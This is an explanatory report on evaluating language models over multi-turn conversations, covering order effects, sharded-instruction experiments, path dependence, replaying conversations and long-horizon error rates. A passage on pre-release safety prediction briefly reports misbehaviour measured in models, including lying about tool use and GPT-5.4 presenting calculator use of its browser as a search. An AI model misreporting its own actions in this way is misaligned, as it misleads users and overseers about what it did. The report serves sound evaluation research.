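Changing the system prompt alone can change the share of positive couplings. In the last model in the table, the one Kang audited, the share rose from 12% when the model was told to answer as a random adult in an opinion survey to 81% when it was told to be a helpful assistant. The change was much smaller in the other five models that Armstrong tested with both prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, the share rose from 19% to 33%.

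The sign of a coupling depended mainly on how the second question responded to the direction, and the strength with which the first question wrote to that direction was a poor predictor. A can therefore influence B differently than B influences A, which is one way to violate the QQ equality. In Kang's repetition model, for example, q is no longer zero if people repeat their first answer more often in one order than in the other.

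### Giving a questionnaire to a model

If a researcher always asks the questions in the same order, each later answer is measured only in the context of the earlier ones. In the chess example, suppose the model says that chess is a sport 90% of the time. The share of "Yes" answers to the hobby question will then be 0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 70% = 43%. If the model would say "Yes" 60% of the time in a fresh context, the questionnaire underestimates that rate by 17 percentage points. Running more sessions in the same order makes the 43% estimate more precise but doesn't correct this error.

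Repeated runs may not reveal an order effect. If the model is nearly certain of its first answer, almost every session begins with that answer and contains the same order effect. The researcher may see excellent agreement between sessions and mistakenly conclude that the answers are reliable.

Counterbalancing leaves half of this carryover in place, as in a crossover trial, so the average for the hobby question is 51.5%. Asking each question in a fresh context removes all of the carryover. The 43% is relevant only if people will give the model the whole questionnaire in one conversation, in that order.

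Correcting the answers afterwards is risky because the coupling may change sign. If it is −1.25 under one system prompt, a researcher could add 1.25 to the log-odds after a first "Yes" to match the answers after a first "No". Under another prompt where the coupling is +1.25, the same correction would double the gap to 2.5. Armstrong's results suggest that the coupling could realistically reverse in this way after a new round of training or a change of prompt, even with the same base model.

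Both studies used open-weight models that gave one-word answers without extended reasoning, so their numbers may not apply to frontier models that reason before answering. Reasoning could weaken the first answer's influence if the model works through the second question afresh, or strengthen it if the model explicitly makes its answers consistent.

Researchers can measure the effect on such a model without access to its internals if the interface lets them write the first answer. They insert "Yes" in one copy of the conversation and "No" in another, then sample the second answer repeatedly in each. About 42 samples per copy give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 40% and 70%. If the same coupling produced rates of 99.9% and 99.7%, detecting it would take more than 5,000 samples per copy.

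## The same task given at once or spread over several turns

In ordinary use, one task often takes several turns, because people leave out details at first and add them later. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) gave models the same tasks both in a single turn and spread over several. Scores were 39% lower on average when the details arrived over several turns. The paper first appeared in 2025, and the 15 models it tested, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from that year or earlier.

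### How the experiment works

Laban and colleagues start from existing single-prompt benchmarks. A language model cuts each instruction into pieces, called shards, and rewords them as chat messages. The first shard states the overall goal, and each of the others adds one detail. The researchers then review and edit the shards by hand.

One maths problem asks how long a boy needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. He gains 12 an hour, so the answer is 5 hours. In the sharded version, the user first asks only how long until the boy is ready for a snowball fight, and gives the numbers in later messages. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting will probably give 3 hours as the answer.

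Each instruction comes in three forms:

- **Full:** the original text in one message.
- **Concatenated:** all the shards in one message, as a bulleted list.
- **Sharded:** at most one shard per turn.

The concatenated form is the main control. If the rewording had lost information, scores on this form would fall too, but they average 95.1% of the full scores. Laban and colleagues guaranteed some of this agreement by discarding any instruction whose concatenated form scored below 80% of the full one in preliminary runs.

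In four of the six tasks, another language model, GPT-4o-mini, simulates the user. It receives the whole instruction and the conversation so far, picks the shard that best fits the last reply, and rewords it slightly. Separate calls to GPT-4o-mini check whether each reply contains an answer and extract any answer for scoring. The conversation ends when an answer is right or the shards run out.

Each task has 90 to 120 instructions, and every model gets ten runs of each instruction in each form. The published scores give these averages across models:

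| Task | Full | Concatenated | Sharded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing Python functions | 72 | 66 | 51 |
| Writing database queries | 88 | 81 | 36 |
| Calling software functions ("actions") | 90 | 89 | 51 |
| Maths word problems | 87 | 86 | 60 |
| Captioning a table | 36 | 36 | 24 |
| Summarizing documents | 22 | 21 | 14 |

Laban and colleagues describe a drop from 90% to 65%, but the averages over all six tasks fall from about 66 to 40. The 39% figure matches the average of the models' relative losses.

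The experiment includes more than 200,000 conversations but only about 600 different instructions, and the ten runs of each instruction form a cluster. A drop this large would remain statistically significant after any correction for clustering, but a gap of a few points between two models on one task might not.

### Aptitude and unreliability

Laban and colleagues divide the drop into a loss of ability and a loss of consistency. For the scores S₁ to S₁₀ from ten runs of one instruction, they define

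average performance P = (S₁ + … + S₁₀)/10

aptitude A = 90th percentile of the scores

unreliability U = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

and then average each measure over the instructions. From the full to the sharded form, aptitude falls from 76 to 65, or 15%, while unreliability rises from 24 to 50, or 112%. They conclude that the models lose a little ability and become much less reliable.

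This division is questionable for the four tasks where a run can only pass or fail, scoring 100 or 0. The usual way to find a percentile is to sort the ten scores and interpolate between neighbours. The 90th percentile then lies a tenth of the way from the ninth score to the tenth, and the 10th percentile lies nine tenths of the way from the lowest score to the next. Both measures depend only on the number of successes:

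| Successes in ten runs | Average | Aptitude | Unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 to 8 | 20 to 80 | 100 | 100 |
| 9 | 90 | 100 | 10 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

For a single pass-or-fail instruction, then, aptitude and unreliability add nothing to the success rate, and they throw away most of it. An instruction that a model solves twice in ten runs gets the same two values as one that it solves eight times. The paper's appendix follows the same rule in its worked examples, where six successes in ten count as an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 100. (One example gives an average unreliability of 60 where the rule gives 50.)

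Suppose every instruction has a 90% chance of success in the full form and a 65% chance in the sharded form. The expected aptitude is about 100 in both, while the expected unreliability rises from 30 to 92. A simple drop in the success rate would therefore look like a loss of reliability with no loss of aptitude.

Averaged over many instructions, the measures reflect how consistently a model solves each instruction, which the overall success rate does not. A model with a 60% success rate might always solve six instructions in ten and never solve the other four, which gives an unreliability of 0. It might also solve every instruction in six runs out of ten, which gives an unreliability of 100. The intraclass correlation (ICC), with instructions as clusters, would be 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. The published averages suggest that most of the loss falls on instructions that the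 models still solve in some runs. This supports Laban and colleagues' advice to start a new conversation when one goes badly, but it doesn't show that the models' ability is nearly intact.

Lowering the sampling temperature to zero gives better evidence of instability. This cut GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8 when it received the full instructions at once, but only from 41.0 to 29.7 in sharded conversations, even with the simulated user's temperature also at zero. Some randomness remains in practice at temperature zero, and if it changes one word of an early reply, every later turn starts from different text. Such path dependence would produce this pattern, but a direct test would edit an early reply and replay the rest of the conversation.

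A model can become less reliable even when an instruction is spread over only a few turns. In a smaller test with 31 instructions, GPT-4o's unreliability was 19 with the whole instruction in one message, 49 with the instruction split into two shards, and 71 with eight.

### Best attempts and simulated users

A sharded conversation counts as a success if any of its answers is right, while a full instruction allows only one answer. With five shards, a model may get five tries. The conversation also stops at the first right answer, so the model can't later replace it with a wrong one. Both rules favour the sharded form, so the drop in performance from sharding would probably be larger if only the last answer counted.

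The simulated user responds to what the model asks, which is more lifelike than a fixed list of messages. But this means that models are not tested on exactly the same conversation, and that some of the variation attributed to the model comes from the user. Lowering only the simulated user's temperature from 1 to 0 reduced unreliability from 49.8 to 38.5 for GPT-4o-mini and from 41.0 to 35.8 for GPT-4o.

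Simulated users also make mistakes. Laban and colleagues checked a sample of conversations by hand and found that about 4% of the user's messages revealed more or less than one shard. The program that labels replies was wrong about 5% of the time. Many of these errors did no harm, since the simulated user sometimes corrected itself in a later turn. The errors invalidated only about 2% of the conversations.

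Such rare errors can't explain a 39% loss. Scores still fall by about a third on the captioning and summarizing tasks, where no language model plays the user.

How well the simulation matches real users is less certain. The simulated user always supplies every detail by the end and rarely objects to a wrong guess. Real users may be less thorough. Laban and colleagues cite an experiment by Chang and others in which people who had to convey a complete instruction through a chat revealed all of it only 34% of the time. But real users can also put several details in one message, or point out a wrong guess as soon as they see it. Laban and colleagues expect larger losses in real use than in their experiment, but the simulation can't show whether they are right.

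### Late information or extra turns

The sharded form both spreads the task over more turns and delays important facts. A model that answers 3 hours in the snowball problem has made a reasonable guess from the facts it had at the time, and the error matters only if the model doesn't revise it.

One variant, called recap, helps to separate these causes. After a sharded conversation, a final message states that the earlier answers were wrong and lists every shard again. On four tasks, GPT-4o averaged 59.1 in the sharded form, 76.6 with the recap and 90.9 in the concatenated form. The recap recovers about half of the loss, and some of that gain comes from having another try. The remaining 14-point gap is likely caused by the earlier turns, including the model's own wrong answers, since the final message leaves no information missing.

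The loss disappears when the model can finish each turn's work separately. Laban and colleagues had GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translate ten-sentence German documents, either all at once or with two new sentences per turn. Neither model did worse in the longer conversation.

In *TurnWise*, Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026) studied this easier kind of conversation in more detail. Each test conversation has up to eight related requests, and every request makes sense alone. The model answers the last request once with the earlier turns in the context and once without them, and a judge model picks the better answer. If the answer given with the earlier turns has a win rate below 50%, the conversation made the answer worse.

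Nine of ten models had a win rate below 50%. GPT-5.2 scored 47.6% and GPT-5 Chat 40.2%. So a conversation can lower quality even when no detail arrives late, although these losses seem small next to those in sharded tasks. The win rate doesn't correct for length. If models write shorter answers late in a conversation because they have already covered some of the material, a judge biased toward long answers would score them lower.

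In this test, GPT-4 wrote all the earlier replies for every model evaluated. This shared history makes the comparison between models fairer, but it removes any effect of a model's own earlier mistakes, which may be the larger part of the problem in sharded conversations.

The length of a conversation seems to matter less than its content. *Is Length Really A Liability?* (Neergaard, Qiu and Chersoni, 2026) tested three small models on 999 yes-or-no questions, asked either immediately or after 5, 10, 15 or 20 turns of filler. The complete question always came in the last turn. The filler ranged from procedural confirmations to hints at the wrong answer. In most cases, longer filler left accuracy unchanged or improved it. The worrying exception was Qwen2.5-7B with misleading hints, which became less accurate as the conversation grew and said "I don't know" less often.

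We can't conclude much about capable models from these results. DeepSeek-LLM-7B, for example, answered only 14% of the questions correctly in a fresh context, so it had plenty of room to improve. The regression also reuses each model's one-turn results as the baseline at every length, treating them as five separate measurements, which makes its p-values hard to trust.

### Medical questions and document search

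Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, spread the answer options over several turns instead of the question. They tested 17 models on three sets of medical multiple-choice questions. In the first turn, the model chooses between the correct answer and a wrong one. In each later turn, the user suggests another wrong answer, and the model keeps its choice or switches.

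On MedQA, which draws on the American medical licensing exam, accuracy after all the suggestions was 16.4 points lower on average than when the models saw every option at once. Guo and colleagues call this loss the conversation tax. It was about twice as large, 32.4 points, when they removed the correct answer and the model had to keep answering "none of the above". On difficult cases from medical journals, GPT-5.2 lost only 2.3 points when it had to stick with a correct answer, but 29.5 points when it had to keep rejecting every option.

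Under their scoring, a single wrong switch fails the question for good, which is the opposite of crediting the best attempt. A model that makes three independent choices, each with a 5% chance of error, gets all three right about 86% of the time. Some of the tax may therefore come from having several chances to fail. An evaluator could measure that part by presenting each choice in a fresh context and applying the same scoring rule.

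In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) extended the sharding experiment to systems that search a document collection before each reply. They turned 750 questions that each required several facts into conversations, and ran 1.5 million conversations with ten models. Answer quality, measured by word overlap with the correct answer, fell by 11.7% on average when the search used all the user's messages so far, and by 16.3% when it used only the latest message. Unreliability across repeated runs of the same question rose by 47%.

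The concatenated form was more informative here than in the original experiment. For some search methods, much of the loss was already present when all the shards came in one message, because the chatty rewording made the search worse. For others, the search found the right documents but the model failed to combine them. Handa and Azad computed their margins of error by resampling the 750 questions instead of the 1.5 million conversations.

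### Newer models and training

Newer models still lose accuracy when a task is spread over several turns. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the six tasks with newer models and found a loss of 33%, compared with 39% before. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks.

*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapted 414 of the original instructions from four tasks and gave them to eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. It scored only the last reply. Average accuracy was 91.7% with the whole task in one message and 55.4% with the task spread over several turns. The eight models don't include the strongest ones of late 2026, so how much accuracy those lose is still unclear.

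For the newest models in the set, the loss depends heavily on the task:

| Model | Python | Maths | Database | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96 → 93 | 95 → 77 | 94 → 43 | 87 → 41 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 98 → 95 | 98 → 56 | 93 → 36 | 94 → 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 97 → 88 | 95 → 65 | 94 → 42 | 95 → 51 |

The database and actions results look odd. Five of the eight models solved either 45 or 46 of the 107 database tasks over several turns, although they differ in size and come from different companies. On actions, Llama 3.1 8B, by far the weakest model overall, had the best multi-turn score, 56%. Something about the format or the scoring may be lowering the stronger models' scores. For instance, a model that requested one action in an early turn and added only the missing one at the end would fail if the checker requires both in the last reply. Scores for individual tasks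 would show whether different models fail on the same ones.

Extra turns also lowered these models' accuracy when they added no new requirement. Two questions clarifying an earlier detail lowered average accuracy from 55.4% to 51.0%. When the user instead proposed a change and then rejected it, accuracy fell to 47.4%. A rejected change lowered accuracy even within a single message, from 91.7% to 84.2%. Part of the difficulty is therefore keeping track of which statements still apply.

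Training can remove most of the performance loss that small models show when a task is spread over several turns. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, trained five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters in two stages. First, the models learned from examples to wait or ask while details were missing. Then each model worked on the same problem as a bulleted list and as a conversation containing its own earlier replies. It was trained to match its token probabilities for the final answer in the conversation to those for the bulleted list, without answers from a stronger model.

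On maths problems, the trained models reached 92% to 100% of their original single-turn accuracy. For example, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy over several turns rose from 44.7% to 71.7%, while the untrained model scored 71.5% with the bulleted list. The first stage alone raised it to 55.6%, and adding the second stage with ready-made earlier replies raised it to 60.0%. Most of the gain after the first stage therefore came from practising with its own replies in the context.

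This is good evidence that the loss isn't a fixed limit of these models, but weaker evidence about ordinary conversations, because the training and the test used the same kind of problem and the same cooperative user. In a small trial where the user gave false numbers and corrected them later, the trained Llama model kept about the same accuracy. Training lowered the smallest model's score on the bulleted lists by 7.6 points.

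### Do the rankings carry over?

Someone choosing between models may not care how large the loss is, as long as the best model on single prompts is also the best in conversation. Most of these studies include both kinds of score, so readers can compare the rankings.

*Quantifying Conversational Reliability of Large Language Models under Multi-Turn Interaction* (Myung, 2026) also compares the same task given at once and spread over several turns. One test checks whether a model still keeps to a five-sentence limit after several turns on other subjects. Another checks whether it picks the right tool, such as a calculator or a weather service, when the user keeps changing the topic.

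The rank correlation is 1 if two rankings are identical and around 0 if they are unrelated. Calculated from the published averages, it varies widely:

| Test | Number ranked | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Graf and colleagues, answers compared with a fixed reference | 10 models | 0.98 |
| Laban and colleagues, Python only | 15 models | 0.95 |
| Laban and colleagues, all six tasks | 15 models | 0.94 |
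| Myung, five-sentence limit | 9 models | 0.82 |
| Handa and Azad, search methods | 7 methods | 0.79 |
| Laban and colleagues, actions only | 15 models | 0.54 |
| Chen, Chen and colleagues, four tasks | 8 models | 0.49 |

Single-turn and multi-turn scores correlate most strongly when the models being compared differ widely in ability. In Laban and colleagues' experiment, the single-turn averages range from 43 to 78, and the same three models lead in both settings, so a single-turn benchmark is enough to tell a strong model from a weak one.

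Single-prompt scores are much less useful for choosing among strong models. The six best models in Chen, Chen and colleagues' set scored between 93.0% and 98.3% on single prompts, and their order was almost unrelated to their order over several turns. GPT-5.6 Luna rose from last of the six on single prompts to first over several turns, while DeepSeek V4 Flash fell from second place to last. The six models' multi-turn scores are also fairly close, at 56% to 63%, so some of the change in order is probably noise.

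A single-turn test that every model passes can't rank them. All nine models Myung tested picked the right tool at least 99% of the time on single prompts, but their accuracy ranged from 37% to 99% in mixed conversations.

Even when the ranking stays the same, a single-turn score poorly predicts how much performance will drop over several turns. Handa and Azad's best search method dropped more than any other and still ranked first. Gemini 2.5 Flash's compliance with the five-sentence limit fell from 96% on single prompts to 89% after a few turns on other subjects, while GPT-4o-mini's fell from 93% to 24%.

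## Rewriting a model's earlier replies to measure path dependence

When a model fails five times in one session, the task may have been hard from the start, or the first failure may have caused the others. If the first failure caused the others, the user can get better results by deleting the bad reply or starting again. If the task was hard, the model will probably fail again in a fresh context.

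Labour economists face the same problem in explaining why people who have been out of work before are more likely to be out of work again. Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, separates two explanations. Under state dependence, unemployment itself changes a person's prospects, so an otherwise identical person without that experience would do better. Under heterogeneity, people differ in lasting ways that the data don't record, and past unemployment is only a sign of those differences. A programme that keeps people in work this year lowers later unemployment in the first case but has no lasting effect in the second. State dependence within a session is path dependence, and heterogeneity between sessions produces clustering.

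### The same failures from two causes

Suppose half of an evaluator's sessions are hard and half are easy. The model fails 80% of turns in a hard session and 20% in an easy one, and no reply affects any other. Half of all first turns fail. Of the sessions where the first turn fails, 80% are hard, so the failure rate at turn 2 in these sessions is 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 20% = 68%. Of the sessions where the first two turns fail, 94% are hard, so the failure rate at turn 3 is 76%.

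Now suppose that all sessions are equally hard but the model builds on its mistakes. It fails the first turn half the time, then 68% of the time after one failure and 76% after two. The transcripts look the same:

| | Sessions differ in difficulty | Failures cause failures |
|---|---|---|
| Failure at turn 1 | 50% | 50% |
| Failure at turn 2, after one failure | 68% | 68% |
| Failure at turn 3, after two failures | 76% | 76% |
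| Three failures in a row | 26% | 26% |
| Failure at turn 2, after an evaluator corrects the failed first reply | 68% | 32% |

As with Pólya's urn and the coins, only an edit can tell the two apart, as in the last row. (The 32% is the failure rate after a correct first reply, which is also the same in both sets of transcripts.)

Long records can help a little. Heckman suggests following one person and checking whether past experience predicts the present within that person's history. Pooling everyone would exaggerate state dependence, just as pooling exaggerated the persistence of scrutiny in Biswas and Lin's conversations. But even a single history can mislead if the person's circumstances change over time. Similarly, if a conversation moves into tax law and stays there, a model that is weak in tax law will fail repeatedly, even if no failure caused the next.

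Heckman found this kind of drift in data on married women's employment. Among women past their childbearing years, earlier work still affected later work after he allowed for the drift, but cruder methods greatly overstated the effect. His estimate depends on assumptions about how the unrecorded differences change over time, because an economist can't rerun the same years of a woman's life without her first job. An evaluator can run almost exactly that experiment on a language model by rewriting its earlier replies and continuing the session from there.

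*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* describes a real conversation in which a user asked for code that groups data with a method called UMAP, and later asked for code that uses t-SNE instead. With its previous reply in the context, the model carried over a setting from the UMAP code and introduced a bug. Without that reply, it wrote correct code. This example illustrates path dependence but doesn't measure it, since the model might have avoided the bug on a second try with the same history.

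### Removing all the earlier replies

In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (forthcoming, 2027), Li, Fu and colleagues made such edits on a large scale. They used five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, and the split-instruction tasks of Laban and colleagues. In finished conversations, they kept every user message and replaced all of the model's replies except the last with "Acknowledged". The same model then wrote a new last reply.

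Across 2,973 conversations, the average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577 on a scale from 0 to 1, a gain of 0.027 (95% interval 0.013 to 0.041). Splitting the instructions had lowered these models' scores by about 0.186 on average, so the edit recovered only about 15% of the loss.

The edit removes useful replies along with harmful ones, so the models' mistakes may have caused more than 15% of the loss. The net effect varied widely by task and model. Scores rose by 0.223 on tasks that call software functions but fell by 0.133 on Python tasks, probably because the edit removed the model's earlier drafts. DeepSeek V3.2's score fell by 0.149 on average, while the other four models' scores rose.

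On the pass-or-fail tasks, 303 of 595 failed conversations (51%) became successes, and 195 of 1,329 successful ones (15%) became failures. Generating the last reply again would cause some changes in both directions even without an edit. If the edit had no effect, the two kinds of change should be about equally common, so the real evidence is the surplus of 108 new successes, or 5.6% of these conversations. (If the recorded conversations ended at the first right answer, as in the original experiment, some of their successes were lucky last replies and the comparison understates the gain.)

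The edit also makes the history much shorter, which might help by itself. To test this, Li and colleagues also tried repeating "Acknowledged" in 264 conversations until each replacement had as many words as the original reply. The gain was 0.068 with the repeated word and 0.069 with the single word, so the shorter history is unlikely to explain most of the gain. But the interval for the difference between the two versions runs from −0.039 to 0.035, so length could still have an effect as large as the 0.027 average in the full set.

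### Editing one reply at a time

Li and colleagues also replaced one reply at a time to find out which replies matter. They left everything before the replaced reply unchanged and had the model generate new versions of all its later replies to the same user messages. They did this for every reply except the last in 237 conversations, which gave 1,440 usable results.

At least one edit raised the score in 151 conversations, or 63.7%. Averaged over conversations, 57.6% of edits had no effect, 31.5% helped and 10.8% hurt. Edits near the end were no more likely to help than edits far from it.

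The 63.7% probably overstates the share of bad conversations that a single early reply had ruined, because Li and colleagues selected conversations that had gone badly. On the pass-or-fail tasks, each had succeeded with the whole instruction in one message but failed over several turns, so its recorded score was 0 and a rerun could only match or beat it. Some had failed through bad luck, and a second attempt would on average go better even without an edit.

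Each conversation also had about six attempts. If a rerun has a chance q of beating the recorded score by luck, the chance that at least one of six independent reruns does so is

1 − (1 − q)⁶

This reaches 63.7% when q is about 15.5%, so fairly modest luck could produce the headline figure even if no edit had any effect.

The figure also combines two groups with very different rates. On the pass-or-fail tasks, 76 of 157 conversations (48%) had an edit that turned failure into success. On captioning and summarizing, where any rise in score counts as a gain, the share was 75 of 80 (94%). Ignoring changes of 0.01 or less only reduces that to 72 of 80, but Li and colleagues had selected these conversations for a loss of at least 0.10, which left plenty of room for scores to recover.

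### Rerunning without an edit

A fair control reruns the same conversation from the same point with the original reply still in place. Li and colleagues ran this control for 219 edits in 40 of Qwen3-14B's conversations. The edited reruns scored 0.085 higher on average than the controls (interval 0.027 to 0.154). The edited rerun scored higher than its control in 57 cases, the same in 127 and lower in 35.

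Both sides of this comparison are new runs of the same conversation, so bad luck in the original run can't explain the difference. This is good evidence of path dependence in Qwen3-14B's failed conversations. But it doesn't validate the 63.7% figure, which needs a different control: the share of conversations in which at least one of six unedited reruns beats the recorded score.

The measured effect of a single edit is also less reliable than the average effect. Li and colleagues took 60 edits with large effects and ran each twice more at temperature zero. For 17 of them, the result (helped, hurt or did nothing) was not the same in all three runs.

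Replacing all the earlier replies in the same 40 conversations raised the score by 0.358 compared with an unedited rerun of the last reply, over four times the average gain from a single edit. One likely reason is that models repeat their mistakes. If a model makes a wrong assumption at turn 2 and restates it at turns 3 and 4, editing any one of these replies leaves the other two in the context. An edit that doesn't change the score is therefore weak evidence that the reply had no influence. The two controls also differ. In an unedited rerun from turn 2, the model can still recover from the mistake at turn 3, while an unedited rerun of the last reply keeps all the earlier mistakes in the context.

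The size of the luck component depends on where the rerun starts. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested whether 13 models could repair failed agent runs in a simulated online shop. The tested model picked one step, such as a refund, and replaced the agent's action there. The agent continued from that point five times. The control repeated the agent's own action at the same step, also with five continuations.

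Each edit needs to be compared with an unedited rerun from the same step, because the success rate of unedited reruns depends on where they start. Canale and Soulis selected 62 failures because they were persistent. Unedited reruns succeeded 3.5% of the time from the first irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, but 27.7% of the time from random steps. From the steps picked by Grok 4.7, the highest-scoring model, unedited reruns succeeded about 4.5% of the time, compared with 55.8% after Grok's repairs. Subtracting 27.7 points from every score would therefore have greatly understated the effect of those repairs.

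*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a related problem in locating the harmful step. Rerunning from turn 2 also regenerates turns 3, 4 and 5, so the run may succeed because turn 5 went better, and an evaluator may wrongly blame the original turn 2. Shah blames the latest step at which a fresh attempt still changes the outcome, because the outcome is settled after that. This rule found the right step in a simulated run with a known cause, which is a much easier test than a real conversation.

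Shah also attributes the randomness that remains at temperature zero to shared servers, where rounding in a model's calculations can depend on how many requests the server processes together.

### Replies the model didn't write

Evaluators can remove a mistake or plant one, as they do in long repetitive tasks. Either way, the model continues from a reply it didn't write, and it may not treat that reply as its own.

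Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this with harmless preferences. For example, a model that consistently prefers indie games to blockbusters gets a history in which it chose blockbusters, and the user then asks for its final answer. In 28% of such trials, Claude Opus 4.5 went back to its usual preference but still identified the planted reply as its own when asked. Across three methods of planting text that contradicted its preferences, it recognized that the text was not its own in 9% to 35% of cases, and it never denied writing text that it had written.

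A planted mistake may therefore influence later replies less than the same mistake would if the model had made it. Replacing mistaken replies with "Acknowledged" may affect later replies in unusual ways, because few models would answer a maths question like that, let alone repeatedly.

A more natural experiment is to sample the early reply several times from the same context, then continue from a good version and from a bad one. The model could have written either in a real session. Both sessions are identical up to that reply, so a difference in difficulty can't explain a difference in what follows. The drawback is that a rare mistake may take hundreds of samples to appear.

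### Recorded users and live users

Li and colleagues keep the user's messages fixed when they rewrite the model's earlier replies. If a user wrote "no, I meant the second file" after a mistake, that message stays in the conversation even after the rewrite removes the mistake, although a real user would then have written something else.

Replay therefore measures how the model's earlier words affect its later ones when the user's messages are held fixed. A live conversation, in which a person or a simulated user reads each new reply, measures how the session would have gone if the model had replied differently, including any corrections, extra details or loss of patience from the user. A developer deciding whether to drop old replies from the context mostly needs replay, since the user will have read those replies anyway. A developer training a model to ask a question at turn 2 needs live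 conversations.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TurnFlow*, compared these methods on tasks where the requirements change during the conversation. In one task, a beginner's inventory spreadsheet gradually grows into a system that would need a team of programmers, and the user then asks for a plan to build it within a couple of months. To pass, the model has to reject the timeline. The pass rates on 200 matched cases were:

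| Method | Fixed in advance | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Final reply only | Both sides of the conversation | 32.5% |
| Replay | The user's messages, from an earlier conversation | 35.0% |
| Live simulated user | Only the scenario | 36.5% |
| Templates | The user's messages, stated plainly | 43.5% |

The average scores with replay and with the live user differed by only 1.5 points, or three cases out of 200, so replay was a good substitute here for measuring the average. The templates made the tasks easier, probably because they state every requirement clearly.

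The results for individual cases were much less stable when the user messages came from a different model's conversation. Chen and colleagues took cases that one model had passed and another had failed, and gave the second model the user messages from the first model's conversation. This swap turned 45.8% of the failures into passes. The reverse swap turned 54.2% of passes into failures. When a model got the user messages from its own earlier conversation, only 3.6% of results changed.

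Selection also affects these numbers. The two models had opposite results in every pair, so any change moved towards the other model's result. The 3.6% doesn't fully correct for this, because it keeps the model's own user messages. A second live conversation with the same model would produce new messages and might change more results.

Still, the gap is large and suggests that a model shapes its later replies partly through what it leads the user to say. Supplying the other model's replies as well as its user messages raised the shares only to 62.5% and 60.4%. Li and colleagues' replays exclude this influence through the user by design. An evaluator could measure it by continuing from each version of the reply, edited and unedited, once with the recorded user messages and once with a live simulated user.

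### Resuming real conversations

Developers also resume real conversations from a chosen turn, mainly to test a new model before release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI samples user messages from recent ChatGPT conversations, deletes everything after each one, and has the new model write the next reply. OpenAI then grades these replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about the use of a tool, and compares the rates with those seen after release. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median prediction was wrong by a factor of 1.5.

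The earlier replies in these conversations come from an older model. To measure the effect, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 continue some conversations that users had started with GPT-5.2 and others they had started with GPT-5.4. The source of the history changed the predicted rates by a factor of at most about 2.5, and some of that difference may come from changes in what users asked about. The worst prediction was for how often GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The real rate was 21 times the predicted one, mostly because the test software didn't match the real product.

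These results fit the TurnFlow comparison, in that a borrowed history can be good enough to estimate an average rate even if it changes many individual outcomes. The method generates one new reply per sampled message, so it estimates a rate per reply, not per conversation. It also can't show whether the new model would lead users into different conversations. In preliminary experiments, simulating further turns didn't noticeably improve the predictions.

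Anthropic resumes real conversations about suicide and self-harm that older Claude models sometimes handled badly, to test whether a newer model changes course. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 73% and the older Opus 4.1 36%. Anthropic notes that this measures recovery from an older model's mistakes, not how well a model handles a conversation from the start. The score therefore doesn't show how often a model would make such mistakes itself.

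## Error rates over hundreds of repeated steps

In a conversation of six or seven turns, one mistake has few chances to cause another, so researchers have built long, repetitive tasks in which every step has a single right answer, such as keeping a running total for 100 turns. They can insert mistakes into the conversation history at a chosen rate and count how many new ones the model makes.

### The same risk at every step

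Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, whatever happened before, and a single error ruins the task. Its chance of completing t steps is then p^t. The number of steps at which this falls to one half is

H = ln 0.5 / ln p

or about 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. When p is close to 1, H is roughly 0.69/(1 − p), so halving the error rate doubles the length. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, point out that short tests can therefore understate progress. A rise from 99% to 99.9% looks small on a benchmark, but it lets the model complete tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success.

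The feasible length also depends on how reliable the model has to be. At 99% accuracy per step, it can complete 22 steps with an 80% chance of success, but only one step with a 99% chance.

In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) tested an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, on a much longer chain. The model had to compute an MD5 cryptographic hash through 196 tool calls, carrying four large numbers from each stage to the next. At 99% accuracy per call, the formula gives a 14% chance of success. With one provider, 21 of the 34 runs that produced an answer (62%) were correct.

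Pai and Xian conclude that there is no fundamental limit at this length. But a per-call accuracy of 99.75% would also give a 62% success rate, so the result is compatible with the formula. Another 71 runs with that provider produced no answer. Some of these were aborted development runs, but counting them all as failures lowers the success rate to 20%, which corresponds to 99.2% per call.

The location of the failures is better evidence against the formula. Seven long runs skipped the same eight of the 64 rounds, 40 to 47, and no successful run did. Independent errors with the same probability at every step would almost never produce that pattern.

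### Survival and hazard

Survival is the share of runs that have had no error so far. It falls as runs get longer, even if the error rate per step never changes. With a 1% risk at every step, 90% of runs survive 10 steps, 37% survive 100 and 13% survive 200. A falling survival curve therefore doesn't show that a model gets worse as a session goes on.

To find out whether it does, an evaluator needs the hazard, the probability of a first failure at a given step among runs that have had none before:

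hazard at step t = (survival at t − 1 − survival at t) / survival at t − 1

In the example, the hazard is 1% throughout.

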